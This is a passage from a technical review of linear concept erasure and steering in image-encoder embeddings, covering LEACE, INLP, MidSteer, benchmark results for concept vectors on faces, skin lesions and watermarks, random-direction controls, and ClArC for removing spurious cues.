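LEACE keeps the overall average embedding in place because this choice of constant minimises the mean squared change. In this example, that moves the average of the images without the concept halfway towards the average of those with it. For an existing head, it may be better to subtract a further πδ, so that the no-concept average stays in place. The bright image at (1.5, 0.6) then moves to (−0.52, 0.6), as it did with the two-vector step, instead of (0.48, 0.6). The mean squared change, which was 1.36 for both groups, falls to 0.36 for images without the concept and rises to 4.36 for images with it. Linear guardedness is unaffected because both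 groups shift by the same amount.

If every image's correct label is known during the edit, an even smaller change is enough. Belrose and colleagues' formula for this case amounts to subtracting (1 − π)δ from images with the concept and adding πδ to the others. In the example, each image moves by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. However, new images seldom have labels, and ordinary LEACE needs labels only for fitting.

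LEACE uses one product to measure the concept and another to change the embedding, so it takes about as much compute per image as projection removal. It should be the last step before the head, because rescaling the edited embeddings to length 1 divides each one by a different number, which can make the averages differ again. If the head expects embeddings of length 1, it is safer to rescale first and fit LEACE to the rescaled embeddings.

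Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using a classifier that predicts each person's profession from the embeddings of a frozen language model, BERT. Removing gender lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also lowered the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the difference to 0.158. Equal overall averages for women and men do not prevent a retrained classifier from treating women and men in the same profession differently in other ways, as happened here.

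### From removal to switching

The two edits that achieve linear guardedness are sometimes the same. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that projection along the difference in means equals LEACE if the embeddings have zero mean and identity covariance. In that case Σ⁻¹δ = δ, and the LEACE formula reduces to h − (v·h)v. More generally, the edits differ only by a constant shift whenever Σδ is a multiple of δ. The entries of real embeddings are usually correlated, so this condition rarely holds exactly.

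The researchers also add a strength β to the formula:

h′ = h − β(v·h)v.

This multiplies the projection score by 1 − β. A β between 0 and 1 weakens the concept, and a β of 1 removes it. A β of 2 reverses the sign of the score, a reflection that turns images with the concept into images without it and vice versa. LEACE-Switch, the corresponding version of LEACE, subtracts twice as much as ordinary LEACE and reverses the sign of the covariance between the embedding and the label.

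In the example, plain reflection maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, x₂). This swaps the averages of the two groups but also changes the covariance between the entries from 0.8 to −0.8, so bright images now have a low first entry. LEACE-Switch maps (x₁, x₂) to (1.6x₂ − x₁, x₂), which also swaps the averages but leaves the covariance at 0.8. It moves the bright image at (1.5, 0.6) to (−0.54, 0.6), close to its true counterpart at (−0.5, 0.6), while plain reflection moves it to (−1.5, 0.6).

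A reflection always works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer changes only one of them. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the embedding with the labels "horse" and "motorcycle". For this single pair, the formula is

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁) [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁).

The edit uses a classifier direction to measure "horse" and moves the embedding from one concept towards the other. If c₂ is zero, the edit is the same as LEACE.

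Gaintseva and colleagues tested the three edits inside the image generator SDXL and used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched a text. With prompts for a horse, every method raised the match with "motorcycle" from 49 to about 69. MidSteer also kept the match at 70.7 when the prompt was for a motorcycle, while either reflection lowered it to about 53. The formula applies equally to frozen embeddings, but this test doesn't show how well it would work on them.

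### Why removal with probe weights is unreliable

Before LEACE, a common approach was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects its weight vector out of the embeddings, and repeats with a new probe until no probe does better than chance. In the two-dimensional example, the AUC falls to 0.75 after the first round. The second round removes the only remaining direction, so every embedding becomes zero and all other information is lost along with the concept.

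When vectors have more entries, each round of INLP does less damage, but many rounds may be needed. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove information about 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT's 768-entry vectors. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one would. By comparison, LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

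RLACE treats removal as a game between an edit and a probe. For a chosen number of dimensions, it searches for the orthogonal projection P that makes the best linear probe as bad as possible:

maximise over P the minimum over probes of the probe's loss on Ph.

To remove a binary concept by projecting out one dimension, that dimension must be the difference in class means, since no other single projection makes the means equal. RLACE searches for this direction by gradient-based training. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT embeddings, RLACE brought gender prediction close to chance with a small edit, but INLP did not. LEACE brought it to chance and was about 100 times faster than RLACE.

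Probe weights are a poor choice for removing a concept because they can also depend on features of the task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the separating plane and the nearest examples. Such a probe also uses task features if these separate the examples nearest to the plane, even when the concept's own features perfectly separate examples with and without the concept, so that task features cannot improve the probe's accuracy.

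Suppose that the first entry of an embedding contains only the concept and the second only the task. The images with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry alone separates them perfectly, with a margin of 1. But the weights (0.71, 0.71) have a margin of 1.41, so a maximum-margin probe gives the task entry as much weight as the concept entry. Projecting out this vector maps (x₁, x₂) to

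((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2).

A head that used only the task entry now depends equally on the task and the concept. The concept is also still detectable, because (3, −1) and (−3, 1) move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2). A second round of INLP would delete everything. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that the first projection mixes the concept with the task in a way that later rounds can't undo, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the embedding.

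In experiments that included three text datasets and a synthetic task, INLP removed more of the task information as the task became more strongly correlated with the concept. In the end, the task classifier was guessing at random. When the initial classifier didn't use the concept, INLP made it either start using the concept or become less accurate, regardless of the correlation.

A common test of whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept and see whether accuracy falls. INLP undermines this test because accuracy can fall when the removal damages something else. Belrose and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had its greatest effect at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE.

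Kumar and colleagues also criticise adversarial removal, which trains a layer to support the task while preventing a probe from predicting the concept. Two versions of the layer can block the probe equally well, in which case training moves towards the one with the larger margin on the task, and that version may still use the concept.

LEACE solves part of the problem. It uses a classifier's direction to measure the concept but never as the direction to remove, and it needs only one step. In the four-point example, if all points are equally common, the difference in means is (4, 0), and both projection along it and LEACE leave the task entry unchanged. If 90% of the images with the concept lie at (1, 1) and 90% of the others at (−1, −1), the difference in means becomes (2.4, 1.6), and any edit that achieves linear guardedness must also remove some of the task. One response is to separate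 the concept from the task before erasing it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, report that this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points.

### How many images an eraser needs

LEACE has to estimate both the difference in means and the covariance matrix, which has 295,296 distinct numbers for 768-entry embeddings. With fewer images than entries, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and with 1,000 images the inverse is very noisy. Estimating the total covariance does not require concept labels, so one can use all available embeddings. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples for the covariance matrix and 1,000 for the part that depends on the concept.

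An error in the estimate of δ leaves part of the concept in new images. An error in Σ makes the classifier direction w wrong and the change larger than necessary, but linear guardedness still holds on the fitting data because the edit maps δ to zero for any w with w·δ ≠ 0. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ reduces the noise in its estimate. Adding a very large multiple turns LEACE into ordinary projection along the difference in means, apart from a constant shift.

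He and colleagues estimate how much remains. For d entries and n fitting images, of which a share p shows the concept, the squared length of the remaining difference is about

(d − 1) / (n·p(1 − p)),

if one first rescales the embeddings so that their entries are uncorrelated within each group and have a variance of 1. The estimate assumes that the original difference is large compared with the sampling error. If the embeddings are also normally distributed within each group, a probe that knew the remaining direction would reach the following AUC with 768 entries and equally large groups:

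| Fitting images | Highest AUC on new images |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 |

A real probe has to learn the direction from its own data and will usually do worse. Still, 500 images per set may be far too few to hide the concept from new probes, even though they are enough for a stable concept vector. Testing a probe on the images used to fit the erasure would not reveal this, because a fully trained logistic probe always has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on them.

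### What nonlinear probes still recover

A nonlinear probe can still recover the concept when the two groups have equal averages. If a score is always 0 for images without the concept and equally often −1 or 1 for images with it, both averages are 0, but squaring the score separates the groups perfectly. In the two-dimensional example, however, both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, so their distributions become identical once their averages are equal, and no probe can tell them apart.

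He et al. got a different result when they applied LEACE to real embeddings, taken from CelebA images with CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE (an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden patches of images). They fitted LEACE on roughly 93,000 images per run and tested new probes on pictures of other people. Averaged over 85 combinations of a task and an attribute to remove, linear probes had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the encoder, which is about what the sampling error described above could produce. Small neural networks with two hidden layers reached 0.86 to 0.90, so the groups must differ in much more than their average embeddings.

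Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Earlier nonlinear erasers used kernels, functions that measure similarity, and an eraser fitted with one kernel often failed to hide the concept from a probe that used another.

Later layers of a network can also make the erased information linearly readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a case inside an encoder where a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in a measure of an object's spatial extent before LEACE. Immediately after the edit, a retrained probe explained none of it, but one attention step later it did nearly as well as without the edit. No encoder layers follow the final embedding, but a head with a hidden layer can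 combine the embedding's entries in a similar way. A linear probe at chance therefore does not show that such a head can no longer use the concept.

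## Measuring whether the edit worked and what else it changed

An edit can fail because the head still responds to the concept, or because the head loses other information it uses. Zaigrajew and colleagues test for both. Three of their measures describe the concept vectors before editing, and two describe the head's accuracy afterwards. Research on language models offers two controls that their benchmark lacks.

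### Tests of the vector

The detection AUC is the share of image pairs, one with the concept (embedding h₁) and one without (embedding h₀), for which v·h₁ > v·h₀. The images must not have been used to extract v. After projection removal, the AUC along v is 0.5 by construction, so it can't show that the concept is gone.

Maximum similarity is the highest cosine between a concept's vector and the vector of any other concept in the dataset:

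MS(v_c) = max over j ≠ c of v_c·v_j.

A high value indicates that removing one concept will also remove part of another. For 39 random directions in 768 dimensions, the value would be about 0.08, which is a realistic lower limit for CelebA. Even a perfect set of vectors might score higher, because "moustache" and "goatee" probably share something. The formula also treats a cosine of −0.9 as harmless, although projecting out v is the same edit as projecting out −v. Taking the absolute value of the cosine avoids this.

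Cross-concept robustness measures how well a vector still detects its concept after the removal of another one. If h⊥j is the embedding after projecting out v_j, then

CCR(v_c) = min over j ≠ c of AUC(v_c on h⊥j) / AUC(v_c on h).

The two measures are closely related, because the projection score after the removal is

v_c·h⊥j = v_c·h − (v_c·v_j)(v_j·h).

If the vectors are at right angles, the score doesn't change and the robustness is exactly 1, even if both vectors represent the wrong thing. Suppose v_c = (1, 0) and v_j = (0.6, 0.8), the concept raises the first entry by 2, and both entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Removing v_j changes the score from x₁ to 0.64x₁ − 0.48x₂. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.87, so the robustness is 0.95.

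Robustness can be well above zero even when the loss is complete. If a vector's AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.5, the level of guessing, its robustness is 0.5/0.81 = 0.62.

### Tests of the head after the edit

Collateral damage is the accuracy that the head loses on images without the concept:

CD = accuracy on unedited images − accuracy on edited images.

If a head correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 lesion images that contain no ruler, and 880 after an edit removes "ruler" from their embeddings, the damage is a net loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy. The edit may have made 20 correct decisions wrong, or made 60 wrong and corrected 40 others, so it helps to report the share of changed decisions too.

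Steering disparity requires counterfactual pairs, such as the same photograph with and without a watermark:

SD = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on edited watermarked images) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on unedited watermarked images).

Suppose a head recognises 48 of 50 clean cat images, 40 of the watermarked ones, and 45 of the watermarked ones after the edit. The watermark lowered the count by eight, and after the edit it is still three below the clean count, so the disparity is 3/8, or about 0.38. A value of 0 means full recovery, 1 means no recovery, and a value above 1 means the edit did further harm. When the watermark lowers accuracy only slightly, the denominator is small and a single image can change the result a lot.

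An edit that pushed every embedding towards "cat" would also score 0 on this test, because all the test images are cats. Measuring the damage on clean images of other classes would expose it.

### Comparing the edit with random directions

Any change to an embedding can lower a head's accuracy, so a drop after an edit may have nothing to do with the concept. To control for this in the language model BERT, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) compared removing grammatical properties by iterative nullspace projection with removing the same number of random directions from the original vectors. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions only lowered it to 89.7%, so the tags mattered. A probe could also tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59%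 for always giving the most common answer, but removing this information did not lower word-prediction accuracy, so a property can be easy to detect even when the model doesn't use it.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment with other removal methods. The table shows word prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

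| Removed property | Repeated probe removal | Random directions, same number | Difference in means | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the first two rows, removing random directions did more harm than repeated probe removal, so the drop after probe removal is no evidence that BERT uses the property. Difference in means and LEACE passed the control in all three rows. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probe removal, though, because it used 779 directions for grammatical relations in a space of 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions deletes the whole vector, while directions from successive probes can overlap and leave part of it.

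With a single concept vector, the problem is the opposite. Projecting out one random direction in 768 dimensions typically changes an embedding by about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length. Almost any concept vector will change it more, so the control is too easy to beat. A fairer version moves each embedding by the same distance as the real edit, but along a random unit vector r:

h′ = h − (v·h)r.

*Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images into robot movements, uses edits along twenty random directions, matched in size to the original edit, as controls. It also includes a positive control, an edit along a different direction that should change the robot's turn. Without this control, a null result could mean that edits at that point in the network have no effect.

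One random direction is not enough for comparison, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that results vary so much between random directions that a single one could, by chance, make a useful feature look irrelevant. If a concept vector has no special effect, the chance that it has a larger effect than all of twenty random directions is 1 in 21, or about 5%. With 99 random directions, the chance is 1%.

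Uniformly random directions also don't reflect how embeddings vary. Vectors computed from two random sets of images, like those Kim and colleagues used to check their TCAV scores, are more likely to point along common differences between pictures, so they make a harder and more informative control when matched for size.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether a drop in accuracy came from losing the property itself. They attached the property's correct label to the edited vector and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. With labels attached, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured about 97% accuracy for all three properties after difference-in-means removal, but only 87% for grammatical relations after repeated probe removal. For images, one could append a "ruler" label to the edited embedding and retrain the prediction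 layer.

### Retraining a probe after the edit

As the two-dimensional example showed, a new probe can sometimes find a concept that the old one no longer detects. Training a new probe on some edited embeddings and testing it on others checks for this.

Testing the edit with a new probe requires three separate sets of images: one to compute the vector, one to train the probe and one to test it. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) proves what goes wrong when the same data are used for all three. After projection along the difference in means, both groups have the same average. Suppose this average is 0 and one group has five images, one of which lies at 2. Leaving that image out for testing moves the average of the other four to −0.5. The image is now 2 away from the other group's average and 2.5 away from its own, so a classifier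 that picks the nearest average misclassifies it. The same happens to every image that doesn't lie exactly on the average.

Cross-validation on such data therefore gives scores far below chance. These scores show that the edit has encoded the labels in the data, though they can be mistaken for thorough removal. In experiments on texts and random data, Johansson could sometimes recover all the original labels by grouping examples that were as unlike each other as possible. In tests with repeated probe removal, the effect was strongest when there were many more dimensions than examples. Fitting the vector on a separate set of examples avoids the problem.

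Nonlinear probes can still detect a concept after linear removal, as *Null It Out* (2020) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) also note. The fresh probe should have a hidden layer if the head has one, or if the aim is to hide the concept from other people.

### How the benchmark works

Zaigrajew and colleagues applied all 16 methods to each of the three encoders, using 500 images per set where the data allowed. They removed each concept by plain projection. They measured detection on validation images where possible, and used test images to measure the effect on the head.

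Several of the researchers' choices affect the comparison. For the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, they tried 20 penalties and kept the one with the best AUC, which favours penalties that detect the concept well over those that edit it well. They left out LEACE because about 1,000 images are too few to estimate its covariance matrix, although they could have added unlabelled embeddings to make up the shortfall. For each of three methods, they tried two variants and reported the one that performed better overall, which gives these methods a small advantage. They used neither of the two controls.

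### Faces: the support vector machine does best

On CelebA, the head classifies faces as male or not, and the researchers remove each of the 39 other attributes one at a time. The table gives averages for DINOv2.

| Method | AUC | Maximum similarity | Cross-concept robustness | Damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
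| Difference in means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| S&PTopK (autoencoder) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| AurA on autoencoder features | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Principal component | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 8.26 |
| LAT | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 2.77 |

The SVM detects concepts as well as any other method, and its vectors are by far the most distinct. Removing a concept along its vectors does 0.02 points of damage, or about one face in 5,000, compared with about one in seven for removal along the difference in means.

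A vector that changes nothing does zero damage, so low damage alone doesn't show that an edit worked. CelebA has no counterfactual pairs, so the benchmark can't show whether the SVM's edit removed the attributes or barely changed the embeddings. A random direction would probably do little damage too, and without testing one as a control, we can't tell how much of the SVM's result depends on having a good vector.

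AurA on autoencoder features shows how misleading the damage measure can be. It has the lowest damage in the table, but its maximum similarity rounds to 1.00, so a typical attribute has almost the same vector as some other attribute. Removing that other attribute reduces the AUC from 0.81 to 0.50 (0.62 × 0.81), which is no better than guessing. The vectors can therefore hardly represent 39 separate attributes.

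The choice of task also puts the difference in means at a disadvantage. As with the moustache vector described earlier, random negatives mix part of the difference between men and women into the vectors for goatees, neckties, baldness, lipstick and heavy make-up, and the head needs this difference. The 15.3 points therefore mostly reflect how far 39 vectors overlap with one attribute, and are a weaker guide to what would happen to a head that recognised age or hair colour.

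Plain projection may also cause part of the damage, because it changes the scores of images without the concept, as it did for the plain horse. For a linear head, it shifts these images' score for a class by −(v·μ₀)(u·v) on average. Projecting to the no-concept average would avoid this shift and show how much of the 15.3 points remains, but Zaigrajew and colleagues did not test this version.

Similarity does not predict damage well either. AurA and the difference in means have almost the same AUC, similarity and robustness, but their damage differs by a factor of 25. This comparison supports the researchers' conclusion that none of the detection measures can replace a test of the head.

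On the skin lesions of ISIC, the contrast is weaker. With DINOv2, the SVM loses 1.6 points and the difference in means loses 9.0, but with CLIP they lose 4.1 and 4.4. These averages cover only four artefacts and can hide large effects in both directions. For AurA on autoencoder features with SigLIP, for example, the average is 0.43 points and two standard errors equal 4.28, so some edits must have raised accuracy while others lowered it. The main results table gives the absolute value of the average, so it doesn't show whether the edits raised or lowered the head's accuracy on average.

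### Watermarks: the order reverses

The watermark test has counterfactual pairs, so it can show whether removal works. The researchers computed each vector from 500 image pairs drawn from all ten classes, then tested it on the two combinations of class and word that confused the heads most. The table gives the steering disparity, where 0 means full recovery.

| Method | SigLIP, "husky" on cats | SigLIP, "church" on goldfish | CLIP, "husky" on cats | CLIP, "church" on goldfish |
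|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| S&PTopK (autoencoder) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| SAS (autoencoder) | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| AurA | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Principal component | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| LAT | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| *Images lost to the watermark, out of 50* | *8* | *6* | *21* | *12* |

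The difference in means now beats the SVM in every column, and LAT does best. But LAT is a poor detector. For "husky" with SigLIP, its AUC is 0.81, compared with 0.99 for the SVM and 0.98 for the difference in means.

The last row of the table should be read with caution. With SigLIP, the word "husky" makes the head misclassify only eight cats, so each cat changes the score by about 0.12. The SVM fails to recover about three of them, the difference in means one, and LAT fewer than one on average over five runs, so LAT leads the difference in means by less than one image. The five runs used different images to compute the vectors but the same 50 test images, so the published error ranges leave out the uncertainty from the small test set. The difference between the SVM and the difference in means is more credible because it appears in all four columns, including the CLIP results for cats, where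 it is about nine images out of 21.

The difference in means outperforms logistic regression less consistently when the pairs used to compute the vector all come from the tested class. Logistic regression reaches 0.09 on SigLIP's cats, compared with 0.11 for the difference in means, and recovers CLIP's goldfish completely. The difference in means still does better on CLIP's cats and SigLIP's goldfish.

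Damage was close to zero for nearly every method in the table, so it wouldn't have distinguished good edits from bad ones. The principal component with SigLIP was the exception. Its disparity of 3.6 for cats means that removing the "watermark" left accuracy 58 points below its level on clean images, although the watermark itself had lowered accuracy by only 16 points.

### A possible explanation for the reversal

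Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that classifiers overfit to redundant features on simple data. Another possible explanation is the distinction between reading and writing directions, but the benchmark does not test this directly.

The difference in means computed from pairs is exactly the average change that the watermark causes, so projecting it out removes this average effect completely. An SVM's vector tilts away from that direction to cancel other variation between the images. The tilt improves detection of the watermark, but projecting out the tilted vector leaves part of the average effect in place, as happened with the best classifier in the two-dimensional example. Choosing the SVM's penalty by AUC would reinforce the tilt.

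The faces differ from the watermarks in two ways. Their negatives are random, so the difference in means includes the difference between men and women and is no longer a clean writing direction. The CelebA test also gives higher scores to edits that leave images alone, and edits with a classifier vector tend to do this because the vector lies mostly outside the directions in which embeddings vary most. The SVM's good scores on faces are therefore consistent with the good scores for the difference in means on watermarks.

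If this is right, the difference in means should do less damage when the negatives match the positives. Results on Waterbirds, where both sets contain the same type of bird, partly support this. Removing "land" with the SVM lowered accuracy more than removing it with the difference in means for CLIP (5.6 points against 3.4) and SigLIP (11.6 against 6.7), but less for DINOv2 (2.6 against 4.5). For text, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) similarly reports that one projection along the difference in means hid gender in word vectors from linear probes about as well as 35 projections along probe weights, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

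The explanation does not cover LAT. If the watermark changed every image in roughly the same direction, LAT's principal component should resemble the difference in means and detect the watermark almost as well. Its AUC is much lower, so it found a different direction. The software may have subtracted the average change first, so that LAT found the direction in which the watermark's effect varies most from image to image. That direction might matter most for the images that the head gets wrong. LAT also depends on exact pairs, meaning the same image with and without the watermark. When the researchers used different images for the watermarked and clean sets, LAT's disparity on SigLIP's cats rose from 0.04 to 3.1, while the disparity for the difference in means stayed at 0.11.

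Measuring each vector's cosine similarity with the change from the clean to the watermarked embedding would be a direct test. The benchmark includes the clean and watermarked pairs needed for this, but the researchers do not report the measurement.

### Sparse autoencoders depend on the encoder

The sparse autoencoder's quality differs between encoders, and so do the results of the methods built on it. The first two rows of the table show how much of the variation in the embeddings the autoencoder reproduces, and the other rows come from CelebA.

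| | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced, ImageNet | 91% | 92% | 80% |
| Variation reproduced, ISIC | 86% | 89% | about 70% |
| Damage, difference in means | 17.6 | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| Damage, difference in means on features | 17.7 | 10.4 | 16.2 |
| Damage, S&PTopK | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Maximum similarity, S&PTopK | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| AUC, S&PTopK | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
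| AUC, SVM | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Computing the difference in means on autoencoder features changes little on faces, as expected from the algebra, but selecting a few of those features has a larger effect. S&PTopK keeps 16 of them and causes almost no damage with CLIP and SigLIP, where its vectors are also more distinct than those of the SVM. However, it detects the attributes less well and recovers only about a third of the accuracy lost to watermarks. The damage may therefore be low and the removal weak because the vector affects little of what the head uses.

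Some methods work poorly with DINOv2, whose autoencoder reproduces the least of the original embedding. On Waterbirds, the difference in medians detects land backgrounds with an AUC of 0.91 when computed on embeddings but 0.52 on the autoencoder's features. SAS scores 0.63 on the same task with DINOv2, compared with 0.91 for CLIP and 0.96 for SigLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that the weak autoencoder also explains why S&PTopK does more damage on faces with DINOv2.

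Even the better autoencoders have a problem with watermarks. For CLIP, the share of variation reproduced falls from 92% on clean images to 87% on watermarked ones. Passing the difference in means through this autoencoder raises the disparity on cats from 0.40 to 0.95, which removes almost all of the benefit. Presumably, some of the watermark's effect lies in the part of the embedding that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. SAS still did better than the ordinary difference in means with CLIP, but worse with SigLIP. These results give little reason to train an autoencoder for a concept with clean pairs.

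### Comparing the encoders

The watermarks reduce the accuracy of CLIP and SigLIP but not of DINOv2. The denominator of the steering disparity is therefore zero for DINOv2, so the measure is undefined on this test.

Zaigrajew and colleagues rank SigLIP first overall for detection and low damage on the two datasets with many labelled attributes, CelebA (faces) and ISIC (skin lesions), but the ranking varies with the method and dataset. On CelebA, the difference in means does the least damage with SigLIP, while the SVM does the least with DINOv2 (0.02 points, compared with 0.20 for CLIP and 0.32 for SigLIP). DINOv2 also has the best detection scores on ISIC. The CLIP model is larger than the other two, so the benchmark doesn't show whether such differences come from how the encoders were trained.

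Editing individual patches may require a different encoder from editing the final embedding. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, connected several encoders to a language model and checked whether the patch that most strongly activated a concept lay on the matching object. It did in 93% of cases with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. With CLIP, editing only the patches that cover an object would therefore often miss the patch that activates the concept most strongly.

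### Retrained heads and damaged images

In one part of the benchmark, the researchers removed all background concepts from the CLIP embeddings of Counteranimal's training photographs, retrained the head on the edited embeddings, and tested it on animals in unusual surroundings. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points with the SVM, 1.4 with the difference in means and 2.4 with AurA, but fell by 1.8 with LAT. The SVM detected the backgrounds perfectly but didn't produce the largest gain. The researchers give no error ranges, so the ranking of the SVM, the difference in means and AurA is uncertain.

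Image corruptions limited how much any of the vectors could repair. The table gives the disparity for two corruptions, random speckles ("shot noise") and distortion like that of frosted glass ("glass blur").

| Encoder and corruption | SVM | Difference in means | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, shot noise | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 (principal component) |
| CLIP, glass blur | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.12 (principal component) |
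| SigLIP, shot noise | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.93 (principal component) |
| SigLIP, glass blur | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.81 (AurA) |
| DINOv2, shot noise | 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 (difference in means) |
| DINOv2, glass blur | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.94 (S&PTopK) |

The best result recovered 30% of the lost accuracy, and most recovered less than 10%. With CLIP, every method made blurred images harder to classify. The effect was slight in most cases but severe with LAT, which had a disparity of 2.67. The SVM and the difference in means had a detection AUC of 1.00 in all six cases, so poor detection does not explain their weak recovery.

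A likely reason is that a watermark leaves the object visible, while noise and blur destroy detail. The embedding of a noisy or blurred image then differs from that of the clean image by a change common to all images and a loss specific to that image. Projection can remove the common change, but it can't restore information missing from the embedding.

### Insertion remains untested

The benchmark only tests removal, but its pairs could also show how an inserted concept affects the head. One could add the watermark vector to the embeddings of clean cats and compare the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from a real watermark:

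(accuracy on clean images − accuracy after insertion) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on watermarked images).

A value of 1 would mean that the artificial watermark reduces accuracy as much as the real one. The head should also make the same mistakes in both cases, classifying the cats as huskies, because a large enough random change could reduce accuracy by the same amount through different mistakes.

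Kravets and colleagues tested both removing and adding concepts inside a vision-language model. They trained the connection between the image encoder and the language model so that image tokens would fit the features of an autoencoder trained on text. This let them subtract a feature such as "dog" from the tokens that showed the dog, or add "cat" to replace it, and check whether the model's answer changed while the rest of the scene stayed the same. Their method improved removal by 35% and replacement by 47% over the best vision-only method. The language model processes the edited tokens further, so these gains may not carry over to edits to a single final embedding read by a small head.

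## Removing a concept that is correlated with the task

In practice, removal is mainly used to repair a classifier that relies on an unwanted cue, such as the ruler beside a skin lesion. The cue is correlated with the task in the training images, so the task confounds the concept vector. Removing the cue can therefore also remove information that the classifier needs.

### Class Artifact Compensation

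*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses concept vectors to correct classifiers that rely on a cue correlated with the task. Its method, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), has two forms. The projective form edits embeddings while the classifier is in use, using the variant of projection removal that gives every embedding the average projection score of images without the cue. The augmentative form adds the cue to training images by giving them the average score of images with the cue, and further training then teaches the classifier to ignore it.

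Suppose the first entry of an embedding is 1 for malignant lesions and −1 for benign ones, and a ruler in the image raises the second entry from 0 to 2. In the training set, only malignant lesions have rulers. A head that adds the two entries and classifies a lesion as malignant when the sum is positive is correct on all the training images. But it misclassifies a benign lesion with a ruler, which gets a score of −1 + 2 = 1. The projective form sets the second entry to 0, which corrects the score to −1 without any retraining. The augmentative form sets the second entry to 2 for every image, so the head classifies every lesion as malignant and has to be retrained to be useful.

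In the simplest augmentative version, one adds αv to a random share p of the training embeddings. For a linear head trained with squared error, this has the same effect as adding the penalty

p(1 − p)α²(u·v)²

to the average loss, because the head's offset can absorb the average shift. The penalty pushes the head's weights u towards a right angle with v. A later variant by Dreyer and colleagues, Right Reason ClArC, directly penalises the squared sensitivity of the classifier's output along v, which for a linear head is also (u·v)². Pahde and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in their retraining experiments, where the choice of vector made a large difference.

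### The first tests

Anders and colleagues began by colouring 20% of the training images of one handwritten digit, so that colour became a sign of that digit. Networks trained on these images were about 99% accurate on test images coloured in the same proportion, but some fell to about 10% when every test image was coloured. After further training on data with coloured examples of every digit, all the networks did almost as well on coloured images as on ordinary ones.

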